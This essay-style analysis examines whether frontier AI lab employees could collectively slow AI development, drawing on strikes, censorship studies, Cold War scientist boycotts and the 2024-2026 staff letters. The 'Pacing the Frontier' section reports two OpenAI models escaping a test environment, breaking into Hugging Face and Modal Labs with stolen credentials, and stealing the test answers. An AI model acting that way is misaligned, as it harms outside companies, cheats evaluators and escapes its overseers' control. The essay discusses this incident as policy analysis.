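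Competition is a good argument against stopping work at one company, but a much weaker one against stopping at all of them together. The Pacing the Frontier letter was a cross-company effort, though signing it required far less of employees than stopping work would, and it had more than 1,300 signatures by September, according to Nolan. Some people at the labs would apparently accept a pause if others joined. In an interview that a commenter quotes under Carlsmith's post, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, considered a powerful model that might be dangerous. He said his decision to pause would depend on whether governments and other companies responded or just laughed and continued, which is a threshold in Granovetter's sense, but for a company rather than a person.

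Other people stay because they think a careful person can do more good inside. Marks gives this as the reason for working on safety at Anthropic. Carlsmith thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and wants governments and companies to hold back superintelligence until people understand how to build it safely. Carlsmith still joined Anthropic, to help design the character of its model, Claude. Sharma's letter gives the argument some support. It lists defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that he helped develop and deploy, work that a critic outside the company could hardly have done. The argument is less convincing for someone in Coxon's old job, which mainly produces more capable models.

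The argument for staying also has no clear limit, because the worse a company behaves, the more a careful employee can claim to be needed there. Carlsmith allows that there may come a point when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own. Employees can partly address the problem by writing down in advance what would make them leave.

Finally, lab employees are self-selected. People who think it is wrong to build these systems mostly don't apply, and those who come to think so, like Coxon, tend to leave. A lab can still have many frightened employees and very few who would stop work, because selection seems to depend less on how afraid people are than on what they think they should do about it. Hubinger, Marks and Carlsmith, for example, are as worried as many outside critics.

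### AI that does the research

Automation may also make employees' labour less valuable to the company, whether or not they are willing to withhold it. If Anthropic's plan to have AI improve AI worked, its researchers would have less to do. Nolan reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that racing towards models that build improved versions of themselves was risky, and that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for AI companies.

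Safety research could also be automated. Marks writes that the plan for alignment, insofar as there is one, is to make models that can align their successors better than people can align current models. If that succeeds, a company will depend less on its safety researchers, who have been among its most outspoken employees.

Sceptics can argue from this that managers will one day be able to give a striker's work to AI. The commenter who expected tens of thousands of new researchers similarly argued that self-improving AI replaces talent with computing power, so a lab could keep operating even if all its scrupulous staff left.

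Partial automation, though, may increase researchers' leverage. Suppose that AI does half of every project almost instantly and a researcher has to do the other half. The researcher now finishes twice as many projects, so each day of absence loses the company twice as much work as before. The absence stops mattering only when AI can do nearly everything. Leverage would probably last longest in the jobs AI does worst, so a small strike there could still hurt the company after AI had taken over the rest. But this period may be short if Anthropic's plan works, because each improvement in AI would then speed up the next.

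### Why staff might act anyway

A share listing can also make employees freer to act. An unusual rule let Anthropic's staff sell some of their shares immediately, according to Märkische Oderzeitung's *Anthropic-Börsengang* (2026). Someone with $10 million in the bank can lose the rest and still live comfortably, and if the estimates Cameron cites are right, up to half of the workforce holds that much on paper. Rich employees who stay may also be good at persuading colleagues because, as a commenter on Carlsmith's post pointed out, someone who asks others to accept a loss is more convincing if they will lose money too.

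Employees who have enough money to strike can also use it to retire. On the day of Anthropic's listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that newly rich staff would leave. If they go one at a time to enjoy their money, Anthropic will lose the people who could most easily have taken a risk, and it will face no pressure to be more careful.

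The argument that employees can be replaced is also weaker for the few dozen people who can run a crucial training process than for the average researcher, because even capable newcomers might need months to learn the job. This gives a company a strong reason to pay those people the most to stay. But the early employees among them may already own most of their shares outright, so the threat of losing unvested shares would affect them less than it would a recent hire.

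A walkout might also work by informing the public, even if it hardly slowed the research. This seems the best of the replies, because hiring replacements wouldn't undo a warning, and people who had seen the work could still describe it after AI took over their jobs. Lichtenberg reports that within about two days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

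But earlier warnings drew much less attention. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar complaint, his post had 6.1 million views, a small fraction of what Coxon's received. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mostly to timing, because by September 2026 a majority of Americans had turned against the rapid building of data centres. He also mentions what Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. People planning a walkout could not count on the reception Coxon got, especially if warnings from lab staff had become routine by then.

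### Data that would help to decide

The labs could answer much of this from their own records, and Anthropic's listing makes this a good time to look. If shares keep worried employees from leaving, resignations over safety should cluster soon after vesting dates and after staff get a chance to sell. If employees stay because they believe they are useful, those dates should make little difference. Comparing employees who signed the July letter with colleagues who did not would help separate departures over safety from ordinary job changes.

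Researchers could test the replacement argument with records of how long posts stay empty and how far projects slip after a specialist leaves. To test the automation argument, a lab could measure how much research its AI systems complete while a team is on holiday.

None of this would show how many employees are waiting for others to act first. In a confidential survey, researchers could say how many colleagues would have to stop work before they joined, and then answer again assuming they would keep their unvested shares. The first answers would show whether a stoppage could spread from a handful of people, and the difference between the two sets would show how much of the reluctance is about money.

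## The view that the political system decides who can act

People who hold this view argue that lab employees can act together only where the state tolerates organisation outside its control, and that scarce skills and valuable shares don't help them elsewhere. If they are right, a movement of lab employees will be strong in some countries and absent in others.

The Pacing the Frontier letter of July 2026 broadly fits this view, since its signatories worked for American-owned companies. But signing rates varied a lot between companies under the same political system, so the system can't explain the difference. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a count of 546 signatories from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and DeepMind, or about 10%, 3% and 2% of the people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn.

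People draw two conclusions from this view. One is that collective action in open societies gives the lead in AI to closed ones, because staff in San Francisco might stop work while staff in Beijing could not. The other is that closed states don't need employee action, because their governments can order a lab to stop. These conclusions are in some tension, because if the Chinese government can order its labs to stop, America would lose the lead by slowing down only if the Chinese government chose not to give that order.

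The July signatories had already allowed for the danger of falling behind. They urged Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and did not offer to stop work. The worry about closed states is therefore a much stronger objection to a research strike in one country than to a letter like theirs.

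### Criticism and organisation in China

The best evidence on what an authoritarian state will tolerate comes from Chinese censorship. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts 2013) tested whether censors aimed to remove criticism of the government, as many scholars had assumed, or to stop people acting together. It defined collective action as two or more people pursuing goals, led or prompted by someone other than the government, which would include a letter from lab staff.

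During the first half of 2011 their software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors could read them, then checked repeatedly which had disappeared. The researchers chose 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to an online video game, collected 3.7 million posts and analysed a random sample of 127,283. Censors removed about 13% of posts overall. Online discussion tends to come in bursts, and the researchers traced 87 bursts to the events behind them. Two people then independently sorted the events by type and agreed on 86 of the 87.

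When a burst of posts concerned an event with potential for collective action, the share that censors removed was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times. The share was slightly lower than usual for bursts about government policies and ordinary news. Censors removed about 80% of posts criticising the state, and about 80% of posts supporting it, when the subject was Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia or a bombing in Fuzhou by a man angry about housing demolition. They removed about 10% of each when the subject was the one-child policy, corruption or food prices.

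Censors left up a blog post that called the one-child policy brutal, but deleted one that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's record on compensation. They even deleted posts spreading the rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation, which had sent people in Zhejiang province rushing to the shops after the Fukushima accident. The only exceptions to the pattern were pornography and criticism of the censors, which the censors always removed at a high rate. King and colleagues concluded that, in this kind of speech, the Chinese people are "individually free but collectively in chains".

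A state can prevent a cascade of the kind Granovetter described with little effort by hiding how many people have joined. Someone who would join after a hundred others never learns that a hundred have joined, so the state doesn't have to change anyone's opinion or even hide that people are unhappy.

The 2013 study could not see posts that websites had held back before publication, and those might have followed a different pattern. To get round this, the same researchers wrote their own posts for *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014). They opened two accounts on each of 100 sites and submitted 1,200 unique posts between April and July 2013. Each account carried one post about a collective action event and one about something else. One of these two posts, chosen at random, favoured the government, and the other opposed it.

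Writing about a collective action event raised the probability of censorship by 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Opposing the government made no detectable difference. Automatic filters held back 40% of all submissions, but they relied on crude keyword matching and were slightly more likely to catch posts that favoured the government. The human censors who read the posts afterwards were mainly responsible for selecting which ones to censor.

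Censors mostly left up posts about collective action that took place outside mainland China or only online. So Chinese researchers in 2013 could probably have discussed a letter by American engineers, and perhaps even an online petition of their own. But deleting posts is among the mildest things a state can do to an organiser, and neither study measured arrests, threats or the posts that people were too frightened to write. Both studies are also more than a decade old, so the room for criticism may have shrunk since.

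Police treat organisers more harshly than other critics. According to Kris Li, they arrested Chen Guojiang, an advocate for food delivery workers, in 2019 for organising strikes and again in 2021 for exposing scandals at the delivery platform Ele.me. The second arrest suggests that people who have organised before have less freedom to criticise than others. The censors followed a similar rule, since King and colleagues counted news about past organisers as a collective action event.

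### The Russian letters of 2022

Technology workers in Russia organised publicly for about a week. After the invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russians in dozens of occupations wrote open letters against the war. *Pleading for Peace* (Smith, 2022) examined 45 of these letters and found that nearly all were organised by profession. The IT workers' letter gathered 33,000 signatures, more than those from scientists, designers or writers. When it had 30,000, a branch of the British union Unite sent the signatories a message of support (Unite Digital Tech, *Solidarity with Russian tech workers against the war in Ukraine*, 2022).

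On 4 March Russia adopted a law against spreading "fake" information about the war, with prison sentences of up to 15 years. Many sites stopped collecting signatures for anti-war letters and censored those they had already published, according to Oberliht's *Open Letters Against the War on the Territory of Ukraine* (2022). The organisers of a letter signed by more than 18,000 art and culture workers hid the text and the names to protect the signatories. The Russian Reader's *The Black Square* (2022) reproduces the notice they put up instead. Smith reports that the appeals had no influence on Putin.

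Russia had no visible movement of technology workers in April 2022, but the letters show that tens of thousands of them opposed the war, which supports Kuran's point about hidden opinions. The letters also show that a state can make a signature more dangerous after people have given it. Someone who signed in February took a modest risk, but a week later the same public list of names could help the police. Anyone who invites staff in an authoritarian country to sign a pledge is asking them to consider present laws and guess at future ones.

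Most of the writers pleaded with the president to end the fighting, and Smith mentions no threat to strike, so the letters do not show whether refusing work would have achieved more.

### When a government can stop a company by order

In mid-2024, taxi drivers in Wuhan petitioned the city to restrict driverless taxis run by Baidu, a Chinese technology company. According to Scanlon (2026), in *The Political Limits of China’s AI Diffusion Ambitions*, the authorities then froze approvals for several months, both for new vehicles and for expansion to other cities. So a Chinese government order can hold back an AI company without help from the company's engineers.

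But the authorities acted after workers had complained. Scanlon argues that fear of protests and strikes makes Chinese local governments surprisingly responsive, and cites field experiments in which they answered 36% of queries from the public, compared with 22% in the United States. If that is right, the closed state did need collective action to prompt it in this case, though that action came from drivers who feared for their jobs.

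A government that can order AI labs to stop can also order them to speed up. The Chinese government wants AI adoption in key sectors to reach 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Halting the labs would go against this plan, so someone would have to persuade the leadership to do it. A dangerous training run also has no obvious victims to petition the city beforehand, unlike driverless taxis, which put a visible group of people out of work.

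### Western physicists who refused weapons work

During the Cold War, scientists in open societies sometimes refused military work even though their countries faced a closed rival. In 1957 the West German government was considering nuclear weapons for its new army. Leading nuclear scientists privately tried and failed to talk the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, out of the idea. On 5 April Chancellor Konrad Adenauer described tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, as especially harmless. The University of Göttingen's *The “Göttingen Manifesto”* recounts that eighteen of the scientists, including Otto Hahn, Max Born and Werner Heisenberg, published a reply a week later.

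The University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto* gives the full text of the declaration, in which the eighteen explained that a single tactical weapon had an effect similar to that of the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. They said that none of them would take part in making, testing or using nuclear weapons, though they wanted to continue working on peaceful nuclear energy. This promise was fairly easy to keep, because West Germany had undertaken in 1954 not to manufacture nuclear weapons and so had no bomb project for them to leave.

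The West German scientists who signed the 1957 Göttingen Declaration refused to work on nuclear weapons, but did not ask Soviet physicists to do the same. They openly sided with the West against communism and accepted that fear of the hydrogen bomb was helping to keep the peace for now. They made no proposals for the great powers, and argued only that a small country like West Germany would be safest without nuclear weapons of any kind. That argument holds whatever the Soviet Union does, which is why the declaration could work with signatures from only one side. Staff at the leading AI labs can't easily make the same argument, because their companies are in the lead.

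The declaration drew worldwide attention, and a mass movement against nuclear weapons spread through West Germany the following year. The declaration's influence came much more from what the signatories knew and who they were than from the loss of their labour.

The American boycott of missile defence was a larger attempt to withhold work. In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a system to shoot down nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", as quoted by the American Physical Society. By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The total later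 approached 7,000, including 21 Nobel laureates, according to *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* by Kogut, one of the organisers.

Although 57% of the faculty at the top 20 physics departments signed the boycott, the programme did not run short of researchers. A Pentagon spokesman said that its university office had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and could pay for only a tenth of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* (1986). On those figures, money would have gone unspent only if the boycott had deterred more than nine in ten of these applicants. The Pentagon had an interest in making the boycott look futile, and some of the proposals were surely poor, but Lisbeth Gronlund, one of the boycott's organisers, also conceded that many people were still willing to do the work.

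Instead of taking the pledge, employees of government and industrial laboratories circulated a letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. Physics Today explained that they had little control over who funded their work, so for some of them a pledge might have meant promising to resign. A professor could turn down a missile defence grant and keep the job. AI lab employees are in the same position as the laboratory staff, which may be why their largest joint effort has also been a letter to the government.

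Many physicists also disliked SDI without objecting to the research. In telephone interviews with 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society, 54% thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction and 29% disagreed, but 77% favoured basic laboratory research on it. An organiser who counted the critics as potential strikers would have greatly overestimated how many would strike.

The boycotters also had a political aim. They believed participation by prestigious universities would lend the programme legitimacy and help it in Congress. Congress became more sceptical and confined SDI to research and development. In *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, the physicist Frank von Hippel (2013) credits this to technical criticism by Richard Garwin and others. The boycott may have added to the pressure, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the criticism.

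### Soviet scientists with the leader's ear

Soviet scientists never organised a boycott like the American one. Their Committee of Soviet Scientists for the Defense of Peace Against the Nuclear Threat was founded in spring 1983 under the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and its chairman, the fusion physicist Evgeny Velikhov, was a vice president of the Academy. The committee wrote to the Federation of American Scientists, an independent group that veterans of the wartime bomb project set up in 1945, to ask whether American scientists still thought missile defence was futile. The Americans said they did, and visited Moscow that November.

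The Americans did not know how much influence the Soviet scientists' committee had. "We hoped they were influential but we didn't know", von Hippel later said of its members in Kurokawa and von Hippel (2021), *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3*. In the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S.–Soviet Forum on Nuclear Winter* (1984), von Hippel, then the federation's chairman, acknowledged that Soviet scientists could show their concern only in permitted ways, but thought it wrong to dismiss the committee as propaganda. At the time, the Soviet Union was holding Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had dissented without permission, in internal exile in Gorky. Von Hippel also noticed that joint discussions focused on American weapons because the Soviet Union published so little about its own.

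They were very influential because Velikhov was advising Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985. Two other members, Roald Sagdeev and Andrei Kokoshin, had led a study which concluded that countermeasures against an American missile shield would be cheaper and more effective than building a Soviet one. Gorbachev took the advice, and over the next two years the Soviet Union phased out most of its own missile defence programmes. In his own account in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear‐Weapon‐Free World* (1989), Velikhov also credits scientists with persuading the leadership.

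This history suggests that restraint in an open society does not necessarily give a closed one the lead. Thousands of American physicists refused missile defence money, and the Soviet Union cut back instead of racing ahead. Gorbachev also stopped nuclear tests unilaterally in July 1985 and extended the halt until February 1987, although the United States kept testing. Reagan's officials replied that Gorbachev had stopped only after deploying a new generation of warheads.

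The same officials claimed that Soviet missile defence was far ahead in some respects, and pointed to a laser site at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. When von Hippel and other Americans inspected it in 1989, they found lasers so weak that a US weapons expert who saw the pictures exclaimed "Toys!" Another American accusation, that a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk violated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, was correct. Outsiders often can't tell whether their fears about a closed rival's progress are justified until they get inside.

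AI is a harder case than missile defence. Soviet leaders could give up their programmes without much regret once their own experts told them that the technology would not work and that cheap decoys would defeat the American version. No adviser could tell a government today that advanced AI is useless. The committee's success also depended on Gorbachev. Its members had been meeting the Americans since 1983, but their advice began to change Soviet policy only after he took over.

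Scientists on each side could do things their counterparts could not. Americans could refuse work and lobby Congress in public, while Velikhov could get Gorbachev's permission to open secret sites. In 1986 he helped an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismic stations near the main Soviet test site so outsiders could check that the Soviet Union had stopped testing. Many members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, disliked the idea. Velikhov later told von Hippel that when Gorbachev wondered whether to allow it, he replied that the Americans were already there.

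A pledge that requires the same promise from everyone would make no use of this difference. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* describes a conditional pledge under which employees would walk away from their work only if at least a set number of staff at each frontier lab internationally had signed. If that includes Chinese labs, Beijing could keep the pledge from taking effect by frightening staff at a single company out of signing. If Chinese staff did sign, Western staff would face von Hippel's problem of not knowing whether the signatures reflected the signatories' opinions, the government's or both.

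### A difference of degree

One objection to this view is that democracies punish dissent too, especially in security work. In July 1985 Donald Hicks, the Pentagon's head of research, told a Senate committee that he didn't much want defence money to go to places where someone openly rejected the department's aims. He later told the magazine *Science* that critics were "free to keep their mouths shut" and that he was free not to fund them. The threat was serious because the Pentagon controlled about three-quarters of federal research money, according to Physics Today's *Pentagon's R&D chief blasts science critics of DOD policies*. Fortune reported that in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused contract terms that its rivals had accepted.

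Authoritarian states allow some professional protest. The Soviet committee criticised grandiose Soviet laser projects as well as American ones, and in 2018 Chinese scientists jointly condemned the creation of gene-edited babies. Wuhan's taxi drivers got much of what they asked for.

The differences of degree are still large. A White House official called Hicks a loose cannon, a senator demanded his resignation, and within weeks he announced that he would leave, though he had also lost a fight over his responsibilities. Hicks insisted that he had been giving a personal opinion and that the department applied no political tests. Anthropic could challenge its designation in court, while Sakharov spent seven years in exile before Gorbachev's government allowed him to return to Moscow.

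Slightly harsher punishment can also reduce turnout from many people to none, as in Granovetter's riot. A state that makes everyone a little more cautious might therefore stop a movement entirely without arresting many people. Two countries with similar numbers of worried researchers could end up with a thousand signatures in one and none in the other.

The objection is stronger when it concerns differences within a country. In 1986, American professors could sign a pledge that American laboratory staff thought they might lose their jobs for signing. Both groups lived under the same constitution, as visa holders and citizens at American AI labs do today.

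## What employees have asked for since 2024, and what followed

Lab staff in the United States and Britain can sign an open letter without fear of prosecution, so their record is a good test of what employees achieve when the state mostly leaves them alone. They have organised four large letters since 2024, not counting "Right to Warn", a June 2024 letter about whistleblowing. In three of them, staff tried to keep their companies out of military work. In the fourth, Pacing the Frontier, they asked the US government to prepare for a possible slowdown, and two of the companies backed them.

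| Letter | Trigger | Demand | Signatories | Share who gave their names | Management's stance | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind staff letter, May 2024 | Reports that Google sold cloud and AI services to armed forces | End military access to DeepMind's technology | Nearly 200 | Unknown | Made no concession | Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons nine months later |
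| We Will Not Be Divided, February 2026 | Pentagon pressure on Google and OpenAI to accept terms that Anthropic had refused | Keep refusing two uses: domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight | About 200 at first, nearly 1,000 within days | About half, when the total was 450 | OpenAI's chief executive voiced similar limits while negotiating a deal | OpenAI announced its deal almost at once, and Google agreed to one in April |
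| Letter to Sundar Pichai, April 2026 | Google's talks with the Pentagon | Refuse all classified military work | More than 600 | Unknown | Opposed | Google signed within days |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | OpenAI models broke into other companies' systems | US support for international tools to pace AI development | 1,134 at launch, more than 1,300 by September | Unknown, though many senior staff gave theirs | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it | Several delays and calls for a slower pace, with no proven link to the letter |

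### The military letters

Time magazine reported in August 2024 that nearly 200 people at DeepMind, about 5% of the staff, had signed an internal letter that May. They asked management to find out whether armed forces were using DeepMind's technology through Google's cloud business, to cut off any that were, and to set up a body to prevent such use in future. By August, management had done none of this.

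The February 2026 letter grew out of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight, and the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI for the same permissions. Staff at both companies urged their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and keep refusing the Pentagon, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

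They believed the Pentagon was playing the two companies against each other by making each fear the other would agree first. They wrote that this could work only "if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. This is Chwe's point about common knowledge, and the organisers acted on it by publishing a running count of signatures. They also verified signatures but let signers stay anonymous, and said they had no ties to any AI company or political group.

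On the first Thursday, Axios counted more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI. Diop's *Google and OpenAI Employees Sign Letter Backing Anthropic in Pentagon Standoff* later reported a total of more than 450, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* then reported close to a thousand. This growth looks like one of Granovetter's cascades, in which people join once enough others have, but increasing press coverage could also have produced it by telling more people about the letter.

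OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks. Hvylya, citing The Atlantic, reports that Sam Altman had said that week that OpenAI would also refuse to let its models be used in autonomous weapons, and that he was already negotiating when he said it. So the plea for a united front failed almost immediately. It is less clear whether OpenAI gave up the two limits.

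Belfield's argument about veto players suggests the result should have been better, because both companies were still refusing and the signatories only wanted them to keep refusing. But employees have a veto only if the company can't go ahead without them, and nobody who signed had threatened to stop work.

According to The Decoder, more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. They asked for the same two limits on Gemini, but Google still went on negotiating. Some staff of rival labs later supported Anthropic in a court brief. Fortune (2026) reported that at least one person, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics work at OpenAI, had left the company over the affair.

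In April, Google employees made a broader demand. According to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), hundreds of the company's AI researchers had signed a letter asking Pichai to keep its AI systems out of classified defence work altogether. A full ban makes some sense, because few employees can see what happens on a classified network, so they would find it hard to check a ban on particular uses. Bloomberg published its report on 27 April and Google agreed to the deal before the end of the month, so even staff willing to do more than sign had at most three days to organise.

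### Pacing the Frontier

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models, one newly released and the other an internal prototype, found an unknown vulnerability that gave them internet access. They then used stolen credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took the answers to the cybersecurity test they had been given. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Axios reports that the models also hacked a second company, Modal Labs.

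The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared a week later and consists of three short paragraphs and a request. The signatories wrote that AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any company to slow down.

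Anthropic had already publicly called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development on 4 June, so the idea did not start with the staff. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told CNN that in the car he was driving "all I have is a gas pedal", according to Quartz (2026). Axios reports that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. Rival companies would have found it hard to agree on a text within a week, so people were probably working on it before OpenAI disclosed the breach. If so, the breach may have brought in signatures without being the reason for the letter.

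The signatories include much of the industry's scientific leadership. Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer, Meta's chief scientist, and DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Hardly anyone from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, seems to have signed. People could sign anonymously, but this mattered less than in February because the best-known people wanted their names to be seen. One OpenAI employee who writes online as roon signed with a real name, but the organisers printed the pseudonym because, by roon's account, they thought it was cooler.

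Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter on the day it came out. OpenAI's statement was as cautious as the letter. The company wrote that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it.

thezvi credits the turnout to the wording. The signatories distinguished preparing to slow down from actually slowing down. They chose the word "pace" over "pause" or "stop", and they did not spell out how bad the worst outcome might be. People with very different opinions could therefore sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, while Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wrote that the world may urgently want an indefinite ban.

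### Objections to the letter

Some critics thought the letter was too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, called it "softpedaling". He wanted it to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. thezvi, who reproduces Soares's comments, preferred Soares's sentence but thought that many fewer people would have signed a letter with the word "stop" in it. Tim Fist pointed out that the signatories did not say what the tools would be or offer evidence that would convince a legislator.

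Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objected mostly to the calls for a slowdown that followed the letter. In an August essay, he attacked the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power is safe (Griffin and Wagner, 2026, *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*). In September he argued that market incentives and legal liability already protect the public. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", he wrote (Kitson, 2026, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips labs use to train their models, has said AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

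Zuckerberg's argument works best for faults that customers notice. Hugging Face was not using the models that attacked it, and one of the two was a prototype that was not for sale, so customers could not have refused to buy it. Liability may deter such accidents better than the market does, but only if the company can afford to pay for the damage.

The question of who should set the pace of AI development arises for both Zuckerberg and the signatories. Shortly after Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares. His objection applies less to the July letter, in which staff asked a government to act, although employees with equity in the leading company share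 some of its chief executive's interests.

### The delays that followed

OpenAI paused some of its training at about the same time as the letter. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to do it, according to Axios. The day after the letter came out, thezvi was already discussing his remarks, so the letter can hardly have caused the pause. In August, OpenAI paused parts of the development of its next model, Astra, over what the model might do in cyberattacks (Axios, 2026). Test results are enough to explain that pause without the letter, too.

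The letter's most plausible effect is Amodei's essay. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the rate at which it improves its models. He took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the letter and linked to it, but the letter was not among the two things that he wrote had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, because it increasingly helps to build the next generation. The second was that the models in the Hugging Face incident had behaved like a fanatical collective. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet.

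Amodei had also signed the letter, so it can't have persuaded him that pacing might be needed. If anything changed his mind between July and September, it could also have been Jacob Coxon's resignation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) notes that the essay came only a few days after the resignation.

On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) from theft and to improve its alignment. He said no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Six weeks is a lot of time to give up when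 the leading American companies are, by Amodei's account, rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is also the first of these measures that looks much like what a worried employee might have demanded.

However, Meta delayed its Muse model for months (Business Times, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months*, 2026) while its chief executive was arguing against a coordinated slowdown. Companies evidently hold models back for their own reasons, so a delay after July does not show that the letter had any influence.

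The letter may still have had an effect that nobody has recorded. A chief executive who calls for a slowdown takes less of a risk when rivals' chief scientists have already signed something similar, and Karpf reports that both Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also went further than the letter he had signed. By early September he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until labs had shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Kuran's theory would explain both men's statements, but so would the breach. Settling the question would take emails or testimony in which executives gave the letter as a reason, like the evidence about Altman's dismissal that came out in Musk's lawsuit against him.

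The letter was addressed to the government. By November the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and had promoted an accord that encourages companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes both. The hotline is international, as the signatories wanted, but it isn't a tool for slowing development. There is no evidence that officials acted because of the letter, and Altman was talking to them about the need for pacing anyway.

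### Letters with and without management's support

Management rejected what staff asked for in the three military letters and endorsed what they asked for in July. The demands differed far more than the methods. Google and OpenAI would have lost a powerful customer by agreeing to the military letters, whereas the companies could endorse the July letter without giving up anything, and two of them already agreed with it. Because employees did not ask their employers for a concession in July, the comparison can't show whether management's support helps employees win one.

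In a related objection, a commenter under thezvi's post argued that open letters work when they put pressure on the signatories' own management, as the OpenAI staff letter of 2023 did. The commenter did not expect this one to persuade a government reluctant to give international bodies a say over important technology. Another commenter, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that such letters are very useful because officials know they can't judge the technology themselves, and a credible public signal helps them justify acting. That reasoning favours senior signatories, since an official is more likely to recognise a chief scientist than an engineer.

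Management's endorsement gives employees access they would not otherwise have. Altman can raise the subject at the White House, which an engineer generally can't do. In exchange, management gets a say in the text. Soares assumed the companies' communications teams had fought hard over the wording, and Altman's remark suggests this was at least partly true.

The signatures are also harder to interpret. An Anthropic employee who signed in July was agreeing with the chief executive, and may have signed out of conviction, to please a manager or because everyone on the team had. None of those 546 people had to defy anyone. A Google researcher who signed in April was opposing a deal that management clearly wanted. An organiser looking for people who might one day refuse work would do better to start with the April list.

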